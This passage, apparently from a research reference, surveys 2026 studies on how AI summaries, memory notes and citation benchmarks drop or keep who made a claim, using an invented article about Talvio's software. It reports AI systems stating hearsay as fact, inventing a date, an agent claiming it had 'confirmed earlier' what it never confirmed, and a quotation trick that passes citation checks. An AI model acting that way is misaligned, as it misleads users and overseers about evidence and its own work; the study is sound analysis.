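Many newer tests break sentences into smaller pieces, often called atomic claims, so that one wrong detail doesn't make the whole sentence count as wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that researchers rarely define these pieces rigorously. In a comparison it cites, two methods averaged 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography.

Whether "Talvio says" survives depends on the rules for splitting an answer into claims. Suppose an answer copies claim 3 in full. One splitter might produce "Talvio sells scheduling software" and "Talvio says its product cuts staff turnover by 30%". Both should pass, although the claim about turnover is now separate from the words that show Talvio's interest as the seller. Another splitter might produce "Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30%". No later step can then distinguish the original answer from one that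 stated the claim as fact. A strict judge would even fail the original answer for the splitter's error.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers the principle that if the original text is true, the claims extracted from it must also be true. This rules out the second split. "Talvio says its product cuts turnover by 30%" can be true even if the product doesn't, so removing "Talvio says" violates the principle.

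In practice, the instructions vary:

- In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators removed "meta-talk" such as "The video shows". These words name a medium and not a person, but the same habit could remove "the company's brochure says".
- *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) keeps "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative. But it discards statements that information is lacking, which would probably include a remark that claim 4 has no source.
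- *CREDENCE* (2026) tells the model to keep the reporting verb and never to rewrite a reported intention as an event. It checks for such verbs with a list of 27. Pareti's count of reporting verbs was many times longer, so the list must miss a lot of them.

Some tests then check the pieces against the outside world instead of the document. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used four such measures to compare human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. These tests can catch false claims that a support test would miss. But if independent trials confirmed Talvio's 30%, the flat version would pass, even though the article's only source for the figure was the seller.

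### Citation accuracy in 2026

Recent research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, often fail even the ordinary support test. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports on 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. Another language model judged topic and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its fact checks.

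For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts they were cited for only 39% to 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at 76.8%, while GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 48.5%. More searching lowered the scores. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%.

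These scores may be somewhat harsh, because when a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may not have belonged to all of them.

Research agents are often teams of models, and a source can get lost whenever one model passes work to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open systems on 20 research tasks and compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

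| Agent | Sentences with a mistake, AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summarising | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarised one document at a time, while the searchers in AI-Q combined everything a query returned. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, and roughly 31% of those were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on a note without a citation.

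The four error types for written text don't include a lost attribution. If the searcher shortens claim 3 to "Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30%", the researcher and the orchestrator can copy the line with its citation and score perfectly. Only the searcher could be marked wrong, and only if the judge reads reported speech strictly. The judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. This is decent agreement for six labels, but it doesn't measure how well the judge handles attributions.

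Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set a harder task. They asked 14 models 222 medical questions based on four American clinical guidelines, and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. A program checked the quotations. A judge then saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and decided whether they supported every point. The results for some of the models were:

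| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

claude-opus-5 scored low mostly because of incomplete quotations. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, its share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

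Quotations could help with grades, because a reader who sees "Talvio, which sells scheduling software, says its product cuts staff turnover by 30%" can judge the claim immediately. But a model could quote only "its product cuts staff turnover by 30%", which appears in the article and fully backs the claim stated as fact. The rules also allow an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, so a model could cut "which sells scheduling software" and still pass.

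The three tests define support differently, and none has a rule about keeping attributions in its main criteria:

| Test | What counts as support | Would dropping "Talvio says" lose marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | The page supports the facts or is consistent with them | Probably not |
| Hirsch and colleagues | The agent's input entails the sentence, and the citations carry over | Only with a strict judge, which would call it a hallucination |
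| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | The quotations back every point of the claim | Not if the quotation starts after "says" |

Different definitions also make the headline rates hard to compare. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) could not verify from the citations 10% to 20% of claims in AI-written investment reports, a much lower failure rate than most models had in *Cited but Not Verified*. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked only whether the cited pages exist. For ten older models and agents, 3% to 13% of the web addresses had probably never existed.

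Better scores on these tests would not necessarily mean better reporting of grades. The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* says no current benchmark follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. Even checking that whole chain might not be enough for a document with mixed evidence, because a checker that rated the example article as reliable would still have to identify who in the article made each claim.

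### A test that asks about certainty and attribution

The clearest exception is the evaluation in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026). It replaces a single verdict on a summary with 30 questions written by a language model, in five groups. The six questions under "Certainty Calibration" include whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests" (question 28) and how far it keeps the source's attribution of claims to "specific agents, studies, or evidence", without turning them into a broader consensus (question 29).

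Question 28 should reveal no problem with the flat summary, because the example article has no hedges to lose. The summary should score low on question 29 because it names none of the three sources. Ordinary support tests lack this question, though it doesn't distinguish omitting the vendor from omitting the statistics office.

The later steps could keep that low score from affecting the verdict. A judging model answers each question on a scale from 1 to 10, and the method averages the answers within each group. Question 28 is about a fault and question 29 is about a strength, so the average makes sense only if the judging model treats a high score as good for both. A small neural network, trained on human judgements of whether English texts were faithful, then turns the five averages into one verdict. If the human annotators ignored missing attributions, the network would learn to ignore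 them too.

With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the method scored 74.9% balanced accuracy against human verdicts on summaries, averaged over eight languages. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50%. Asking the same model for a direct verdict scored 70.1%. On answers based on retrieved passages, the method scored 81.6% and the direct verdict 76.7%. These figures all measure the final verdict, so the judge might answer question 29 much better or much worse.

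One of the questions for such answers is even closer to evidential grade. It asks how far the evidence attributes a claim to "a credible source or original provider of information". Claim 4 should score poorly here, but the method would count that against the answer even if the answer had openly said that the figure had no source. A low score for the evidence alone can't show whether the answer's wording matches the strength of the evidence, which is what needs checking.

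### A score that counts grades

The following score is a construction of this reference, and nobody has tested it. It compares the grade of each claim in the source with the grade that a reader could infer from the answer alone. Take the flat summary and this more careful one:

> Youth unemployment is 11.4%, according to official figures. An unnamed ministry official says a hiring subsidy will end in January. Talvio says its own software cuts staff turnover by 30%. About 40% of restaurants use such software, though the article gives no source for this.

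Each cell below shows which summary gives the claim that grade.

| Grade in the article | Official statistic | Unnamed official | Vendor claim | No source, and says so | Flat assertion | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistic (claim 1) | Careful | | | | Flat | |
| Unnamed official (claim 2) | | Careful | | | Flat | |
| Vendor claim (claim 3) | | | Careful | | Flat | |
| No source (claim 4) | | | | Careful | Flat | |

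If the source has n claims, the answer includes m of them, and r of those keep their grade, then:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{r}{m}$$

Inflation is the share of the m claims that the answer presents as better supported than the source did, and deflation is the share it presents as worse supported. Counting them requires at least a rough ranking of the grades. Here an official statistic ranks above the other three grades, which have no order among themselves. A flat assertion ranks equal to an official statistic, because stating something plainly implies that the writer knows it. "Other change" covers claims whose backing changes or disappears without moving up or down this ranking.

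| Summary | Coverage | Retention | Inflation | Deflation | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Careful | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Reportedly" added to every flat claim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Claim 1 only, with its source | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The flat summary inflates claims 2, 3 and 4. It also loses the source of claim 1, but doesn't make the figure sound stronger. The row with "reportedly" shows that a model can't earn a good score by hedging everything, because the word deflates claim 1 and hides the sources of claims 2 and 3.

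The summary in the last row keeps only the easiest claim, so it has perfect retention but leaves out three quarters of the article. This is why coverage has to be reported beside retention. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a small model that writes research briefs on a laptop. It measures both the share of cited claims that their sources support and the share of relevant papers that the brief cites. With the most text per source, support was 0.58 whether the model used the right papers or whatever its search had found. But multiplying support by the share of relevant papers cited gave 0.33 with the right papers and 0.22 with the search results. Multiplying coverage by retention in the same way gives 100% for the careful summary, 25% for the one with a single claim, and 0% for the other two.

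Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the flat summary arguably keeps the grade of claim 4, since it repeats an unsourced figure much as the article gave it. Counting the claim that way would put the summary's retention at 25% and its inflation at 50%. The table counts it as inflation because a reader of the article can see that only this figure lacks a source, while a reader of the flat summary can't.

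The score also treats all claims as equally important. Annotators would have to limit claim 4's category to disputable statements. The careful summary has 44 words and the flat one has 22, so a fair comparison would give every model the same word limit.

Before anyone used the score to rank models, at least two people would need to grade the same answers independently, and a model judge would need to match their grades. Agreement should be reported separately for each grade, because a single average could be high even if the judge missed every unnamed official. The Santa Clara benchmark shares this weakness.

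## What happens to grades in stored notes, and do labelled fields protect them?

Assistants often answer from notes they made earlier, and those notes frequently keep a claim but lose its grade. Writing the grade as a labelled field makes it more likely to survive but far from guarantees it. A link to the original words probably protects better, because a reader can follow it even when the note has lost the grade. Most of the direct evidence comes from three 2026 papers by Kwon, an independent researcher working alone and mostly with constructed material. Two other teams have found related losses in long conversations and a coding session.

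### Why assistants compress what they read

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and long inputs cost more and can make its answers worse. An assistant that works for hours, or remembers a user between conversations, therefore has to shorten what it has read. Coding assistants typically use *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the limit is near. Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem pick facts out of conversations and store them for later. In both cases, the assistant then works from the note, often without the original text.

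Attributions and hedges are the easiest words to cut. Kwon points out in *FACTWASH* (2026) that developers tune these systems for task accuracy, speed and length. A note that keeps an answer but drops its source does well on all three. Claim 3 takes 13 words in the example article, while "Talvio product cuts staff turnover by 30%" takes seven and still answers the question a restaurant owner is most likely to ask. Deleting "by 30%" instead would save two words and make the note nearly useless.

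The loss can also make an error permanent. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), an earlier paper by Kwon, tested whether models could correct a wrong conclusion in a stored note. With the best note format, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the conclusion every time if the note kept the material behind it. None of the three models ever did so when the note had dropped that material.

### How a remark becomes a fact

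In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) traced a remark from a conversation to a later decision. In each invented session, someone mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator, and the conversation then moved on. Her real access level later fell to "viewer". Either mem0 or LangMem turned the session into stored facts, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used to decide whether to grant Alice's access requests.

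When the session included the news that Alice had lost her admin rights, both mem0 and LangMem updated the note, and the model didn't wrongly grant any of her requests. When the change happened outside the session, both kept an unqualified statement such as "Alice was promoted to admin and is handling deploys", and the model wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each condition had only 16 requests.

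This test mixes two problems because the remark was both out of date and overstated. A note that kept the original tentative wording would have been just as out of date, but Kwon argues that it would have given the model a reason to check.

Sometimes the rewrite also adds detail. In a run for *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave mem0 the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The stored version began "Alice was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". The rumour contained no date, and the invented one makes the stored version read like a staff record.

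To find out which words matter, Kwon skipped the memory products and put differently worded notes straight into the prompt. All of them claimed, falsely, that Alice was an admin. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted access:

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
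| Attributed to a user ("a user states") | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% is the highest rate possible with this mix of requests, so the model trusted the note completely. Confident wording had this effect with or without an attribution, while hedged wording mostly didn't. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 distinguished much between an official record and a user's remark, though a reader who weighed sources would trust the record more. When a confident note falsely *lowered* Alice's access level, all three models tested refused every request that she was entitled to make, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the results.

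This is a problem for the example article, which has three attributions and no hedges. A note that kept "Talvio says" would warn a human reader, but it might hardly change how a model used the 30% figure. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because a yes-or-no decision can hide a small drop in confidence like the one "someone said" produced in models. An unidentified user also has no obvious reason to mislead, whereas a software seller does.

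The word "reportedly" had surprisingly little effect. Four of the five models trusted "Alice is reportedly an admin" as fully as the unhedged version, and Llama trusted it nearly as much. Kwon then read the reasons that three models gave for granting access. GPT-4o-mini and Llama ignored the word in all 19 of their grants. In 18 of 19 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the information as unverified, or something similar, but still granted access. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in a follow-up, granted only 5% of requests across a set of hearsay wordings, so newer models may handle them better.

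### Warnings, second sources and better instructions

Attaching an "unverified" tag to a confident note was much less effective than rewording the claim. In one access test, untagged notes led to wrong grants 77% of the time. With the tag, the rate fell to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 71% for Llama, and it didn't change for GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. Kwon argues that a tag leaves the confident sentence intact, so the model can act on the sentence and ignore the tag. That is plausible, but "recorded but never verified" in the table above means almost the same as the tag and stopped nearly every wrong grant, so small differences in wording or set-up evidently matter a lot.

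The tag also led Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass 74% of decisions to a person when the note was correct. A stronger instruction not to trust the note stopped the wrong grants in the access test, but it also made all five models pass every decision to a person, even when the note was correct.

Adding a second source worked much better. When three of the models could also see a staff directory, they made no wrong grants, approved the legitimate requests and passed nothing on. The directory was always right, so this was an easy version of the problem. Still, a restaurant owner would probably gain more from an independent figure for staff turnover than from a warning attached to Talvio's figure.

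Instructing the memory system to preserve the speaker's hedges, attributions and dates also cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, without making notes of confident statements less confident. The choice of product matters too. Kwon tested Zep, which stores facts as a network of dated relationships, on twelve invented people. It never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it removed the attribution from an attributed claim all twelve times. The attribution can still be recovered because Zep also keeps the original message.

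### Checking a note against its source

*FACTWASH* is also the name of a free program that compares each new note with the text it came from. It uses word lists to look for negations, conditions, hedges, attributions and dates that are missing from the note. Kwon tested the lists on sentences that other researchers had labelled, including the PolNeAR collection for attributions.

| What the word list looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
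|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attributions | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Precision is the share of the program's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases it found. A list of terms can cover nearly all the explicit ways to say "not" in English because there are few of them. There are far more ways to attribute a claim, and the list missed half of the attributions. Adding terms barely helps with new phrasings. Kwon wrote some unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to catch them, which raised recall on those phrases from 25% to 92%, but recall on a fresh set of similar phrases was 14%.

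A language model finds more hedges and attributions because it doesn't depend on a list. Claude Haiku 4.5 read one sentence at a time, decided whether it contained a hedge or an attribution, and quoted the words that showed it. On 200 sentences for each task, recall rose from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attributions, and precision stayed about the same.

The released version lets the model cancel a warning but not raise one, so that improvement doesn't mean the program catches more bad notes. When Kwon let the model raise warnings on real notes, it raised three, all of them wrong.

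Asking a model to judge the whole note was no better than using word lists. In a set of 44 notes, 20 of them misleading, the word lists caught 19 of the misleading notes, Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six. The models tended to accept misleading notes because they preserved the "core fact"; a support test has a similar weakness. However, the models raised far fewer false alarms, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than the lists on a separate set of deliberately unusual phrasings.

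How often do notes fail in this way? Kwon sorted two sets of bad notes by what had gone wrong:

| Source of the notes | Bad notes | Lost a hedge, attribution, negation or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing hearsay | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Business emails | 29 | 2 (7%) |

These figures are shares of the bad notes, although *Explicit, Not Longer* later describes them as shares of all notes. Most of the bad email notes contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. According to one, Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, but the sender had only asked them both whether logistics could build a report.

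The gap between the two settings is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Kwon built the conversations to contain hearsay and was the only person labelling the notes. Kwon later relabelled 40 of the email notes and gave the same label only 70% of the time.

News articles, like the hearsay conversations, contain many claims that come from someone else, but dropping an attribution from news isn't always a mistake. When Kwon ran the program on an existing set of machine-written news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators considered free of errors, partly because it treated harmless cuts, such as dropping "according to the AP", as errors. It presumably couldn't distinguish these from cuts that removed "Talvio says".

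### Labelled fields against bracketed asides

If lost grades are hard to detect, a memory system could write them in a form that is harder to lose. Kwon proposed a record with four fields: CLAIM, SOURCE, CERTAINTY and AS_OF (the time at which the claim held). *Explicit, Not Longer* tests whether this helps.

Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two formats, with the same grade in both. One format put the source and certainty in labelled fields, and the other put them in a bracketed aside, such as "(per Talvio; not independently checked)". A model then compressed the note and seven unrelated ones into either 25 or 12 words. The same model was then given only the compressed text and the claim to look for, and judged whether the claim was stated as a fact, stated with a qualification or missing. Each claim went through three runs at each length, giving 360 results per format.

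| Model | Grade survived, labelled field | Grade survived, aside | Claims that did better as a field | Claims that did better as an aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |

The remaining claims were ties. The advantage was about 15 points for both models, but even in the better format Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the grade more than two-thirds of the time.

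Losing a grade does less harm when the whole claim is dropped than when the claim is stored as a bare fact. With the 25-word limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 45% of claims with grades in labelled fields and 52% of those with grades in asides. The more important difference is that it stored 11% of the field claims as bare facts, compared with 28% of the asides. With looser limits, the format made little difference because the model had room to keep everything.

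Kwon then wrote 60 more claims and published a prediction before running the test again on Claude Haiku 4.5. The field's advantage was 15.6 points, almost exactly the same as before. Of the claims, 38 did better as a field and one did better as an aside.

A labelled record differs from an aside in several ways, so Kwon also ran an ablation, testing versions that changed fewer things at a time.

| Change to the note | Claude Haiku 4.5 (points) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (points) |
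|---|---|---|
| Add labels to parts already on separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Put the parts on separate lines, without labels | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Take the aside out of its brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Spell out the unbracketed words in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Pad the aside with irrelevant words | +0.8 | −10.3 |
| Replace the aside with a full labelled record | +15.8 | +15.3 |

The first two changes together turn an aside into a labelled record. The next two turn it into plain sentences such as "This came from Talvio. It is not independently checked." Plain sentences did about as well as fields, with no detectable difference on either model. Labels helped both models. Full sentences made a big difference to one model and almost none to the other, and extra length helped neither. The apparent harm from extra length is doubtful, because it became a gain when Kwon scored the same notes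 with word lists instead of a model. Scoring with word lists also showed no benefit from labels, though the lists can't detect most of the labels.

A program can detect a missing source more easily in a labelled field than in a sentence. It only has to check whether SOURCE is empty, whereas in a sentence it has to recognise an attribution in any wording. But it generally can't tell whether the entry is right. It can catch "CERTAINTY: asserted" on a rumour only if it recognises the hedging in the original text.

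The format did worst with claims whose sources disagreed. In one, the sales team said the Helsinki office handled a client, while the account plan listed Berlin. A single SOURCE field had to hold both, so it became the kind of crowded clause the format was meant to avoid. On seven claims like this, the format's advantage shrank to 12 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and to roughly zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate record for each source might solve the problem, but Kwon hasn't tested this.

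The paper also lists nine claims that Kwon made in earlier drafts and later withdrew. Three had been headline claims, including one about which grammatical feature causes the effect. An early test with ten claims, all about office work, suggested that fields did not help Claude Sonnet models, but the larger test contradicted this. A software bug excluded some of the clearest cases of a surviving grade and inflated the measured advantage from 4.0 to 9.3 points.

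Kwon is more open about mistakes than most authors, which makes the remaining results easier to trust. But so many reversals also show how much the results can depend on which claims are chosen. The repeat test best addresses this concern, although Kwon wrote those claims too and has reported full results for only two models, both from one company.

A bigger gap is that *Explicit, Not Longer* measures whether the grade survives, but not whether a model later acts on it. A record with an unhedged CLAIM line and a separate CERTAINTY line looks a lot like a confident note with an "unverified" tag, and several models ignored such tags in *Manufactured Confidence*. Until someone tests survival and use together, it seems wise to state the source in the claim itself as well as in a field.

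### What other researchers have found

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 unedited notes that models had written about long conversations. About a fifth made claims that the conversations didn't support, even after a wider search for evidence. In one, the model wrote that a woman "is actively building" a sports academy when she only hoped to found it. Claim 2 could change in the same way, from saying that an official expects a subsidy to end to saying that it has ended. Models did most of the labelling, but human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

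Repeated rewriting seems to make this worse. Liu and Zhao tracked notes that models extracted and then merged several times. At first, 12% to 16% of the notes changed whether an event was described as planned, uncertain or real. By the fourth round, 78% to 93% did. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

They also confirm that models are lenient checkers, letting through 59% to 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and the method. Asking for more detailed checks made Gemma too strict. When it had to confirm four extra facts, all of them true, its acceptance of valid notes fell from 93% to 3%.

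The other independent test is in Woolford and Suzuki's *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which studied one coding session in detail. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, had worked out how to clean up text that a user copies with the mouse, but compaction happened before it wrote any code. They restarted the session from that moment many times, varying only the compaction method.

Of the 35 standard summaries, 26 stated flatly that the plan was impossible, although the agent had resolved its doubts and concluded that the plan was possible. Some agents then mistook this claim for their own finding and trusted it, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way to do it.

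| Method of compaction | Runs that continued the original plan |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| Record keeping the agent's visible words verbatim | 24 of 35 |
| The same record, without guidance on how to treat it | 20 of 35 |
| Digest of the session | 12 of 35 |
| Standard summary | 13 of 35 |

The guidance told the agent, among other things, to distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence. Any effect of removing it was too small to establish, which fits Kwon's finding that labels and warnings matter less than the wording of the record. The false verdicts can't fully explain why summaries did poorly, since several agents overcame them. The contrast was starker with GPT-6.1 Terra, where no run continued the plan after a standard summary, compared with 14 of 20 after a version of the verbatim record.

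Woolford and Suzuki designed the verbatim method themselves and tested a single case, which concerns an agent's own conclusions, not claims from outside sources like Talvio. Still, it shows that the problem isn't limited to invented stories about Alice.

Notes can also lose sources while keeping the facts. *REMORY* (2026) compressed collections of documents from about 97,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,400, then gave the model some extra learned memory. The score for citing the right sources rose by 4.0 points, while the share of relevant findings in its answers rose by only 0.4.

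### Keeping a link to the original words

A different approach is to let the note lose the grade but keep a path back to it. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system called CAMS for summarising several documents at once. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract.** A model breaks each document into single claims and copies out the words that support each one. For claim 3, it might write "Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30%" and copy the article's whole sentence.
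2. **Locate.** An ordinary program searches the document for the copied words and stores their position, called a span. If it can't find a close match, it discards the claim.
3. **Cluster.** The system groups claims from different documents that mean the same thing and keeps all their spans. It also links claims that contradict each other.
4. **Select.** It chooses claims that seem important, have good support in their own quotations and don't repeat one another.
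5. **Rewrite.** A model turns the chosen claims into a summary and ends each sentence with the identifiers of the claims it used. The program converts these into links.

A final check repairs or deletes sentences that their spans don't support. Every remaining sentence is linked to specific words in a document, even if the models performed badly. Guan stresses that only the link is guaranteed, and the linked words may still not support the sentence.

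Guan compared CAMS with Attribute First, an earlier method that picks source passages before writing, and with a model that simply summarised with citations. The first three measures come from news summaries, and the last from stories where the sources disagreed.

| Measure | Simple citations | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 59% | 76% | 84% |
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
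| Time for a person to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary showed | 18% | 22% | 61% |

When the evidence for a claim was spread across several documents, CAMS also found 64% of it, compared with 38% for Attribute First. CAMS costs about eight times as much as a simple summary and takes 75 seconds instead of 10. The extra cost and time seem worthwhile if someone will check the report, but wasteful if they will only skim it.

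None of these results measures grades, and the records that Guan released have no field for who made a claim. The link to the source can still show who made it. In one example, about a drug recall, a claim links to the words "the company said the impurity came from a third-party solvent supplier". A contradicting claim links to a passage about investigators who traced the contamination to the company's own plant. A reader who follows both links can see that the company has an interest in blaming its supplier, although this isn't in the records. Similarly, a line that gave Talvio's 30% without attribution would link back to "Talvio, which sells scheduling software, says".

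This only works if the span is long enough and someone looks at it. If the model copied only the words after "says", the reader would have to open the article and read what comes just before them. Some evidence may be further away. Liu and Zhao found that 43% to 51% of their notes cited passages that weren't enough to support them, and that other parts of the conversation supplied the missing evidence in about 60% of those cases. An article might likewise explain what Talvio sells, then quote the figure three paragraphs later.

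CAMS also treats a claim as more important if it appears in more documents. Three reprints of Talvio's press release would therefore make the 30% figure more likely to reach the summary.

### The example article as labelled records

Fields and links work well together. The table puts the example article's claims into Kwon's format and adds the words that a CAMS-style link would lead to:

| CLAIM | SOURCE | CERTAINTY | AS_OF | Linked words |
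|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment among under-25s rose to 11.4% | National statistics office | Asserted | Period not stated | "Unemployment among under-25s rose to 11.4%, the national statistics office said." |
| 2. A hiring subsidy will end in January | One ministry official, who asked not to be named | Asserted | Date of remark not stated | "A ministry official who asked not to be named said a hiring subsidy will end in January." |
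| 3. Talvio's product cuts staff turnover by 30% | Talvio, which sells the product | Asserted | Not stated | "Talvio, which sells scheduling software, says its product cuts staff turnover by 30%." |
| 4. About 40% of restaurants use scheduling software | None stated | Asserted | Not stated | "About 40% of restaurants use such software." |

The CERTAINTY column is the same for every claim because the article hedges none of them. The grades are entirely in the SOURCE column, so a model that shortened these records by dropping the source would lose them. A fifth field for the kind of source, with values such as "official statistic" and "vendor claim", would make the grade more explicit and let a program count the claims of each kind, though nobody seems to have tested one.

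The format helps most with claim 4, because a record has a field for the missing source. That field should say "None stated" rather than be left blank, so that a program can distinguish a claim with no stated source from a field the model forgot to fill in. The link is less useful for this claim, because it leads to a sentence that looks as confident as the note.

Other developers and researchers are converging on similar designs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that every stored item include its source type, date, supporting evidence and confidence. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores sourced facts separately from the model's own inferences. Both papers argue for a design, but neither provides evidence that models will use the fields well.

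The AS_OF column shows that the article doesn't give the period its unemployment figure covers. A memory system could at least add the publication date, so that nobody quotes the 11.4% as current two years later. Recording what a claim rests on can also show when it needs rechecking. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) found that agents that did this were nearly as safe as agents that rechecked everything, with 37% fewer checks, as long as the reasons were in the note. Claim 2 rests on one official's remark, so an assistant planning a hire in December should look for a ministry announcement first.

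## Should an answer say who made a claim, or how far to believe it?

An answer should normally say who made a claim before saying how far to believe it, because readers can use the source to form their own judgement but can't identify the source from a rating alone. Naming the source is not always enough, though. A restaurant owner who reads that "an unnamed official said so" may have no idea how often unnamed officials turn out to be right. Intelligence services and medical reviewers have used formal ratings for decades, and studies of those ratings show what a model would gain and lose by adopting one.

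### One article, two kinds of answer

The table applies both aims to the example article. Reporting provenance means filling in the second column. Giving a probability means choosing a statement like those in the third column and then finding the information in the fourth.

| Claim | Provenance | What a probability might refer to | What the article leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The national statistics office published it | The true rate is within half a point of 11.4% | The survey's margin of error |
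| 2 | One unnamed official said it | The subsidy ends in January | The official's job, motives and record |
| 3 | Talvio said it about its own product | A typical restaurant that buys the product would lose 30% fewer staff | Any trial or customer data |
| 4 | The article gives no source | The true share is between 35% and 45% | Who counted, when and how |

A model can report provenance from the article alone. For a probability, it has to add knowledge of its own, including a view of how likely the claim was before anyone made it. Let H be the statement that Talvio's product really cuts turnover by about 30%, and S the fact that a particular source says so. Bayes' rule gives:

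$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the source's statement supports the claim. Suppose a seller would advertise the figure 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The fraction is then 1.5, and a reader who was 20% confident in the figure should become only 27% confident. If an independent university team would report the figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, the fraction is 8, and the same reader should become 67% confident. These numbers are invented, but they show why claim 3 deserves only a little weight.

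The main problem with giving a single probability is that it includes the model's own starting guess. A reader who started at 50% should end at 60% after hearing from the seller, not at the model's 27%. An owner who has already tried similar software may have a better starting guess than the model, though she probably knows less about how often software companies exaggerate. The choice between provenance and rating therefore depends partly on whether the reader or the model knows more about the subject and the source.

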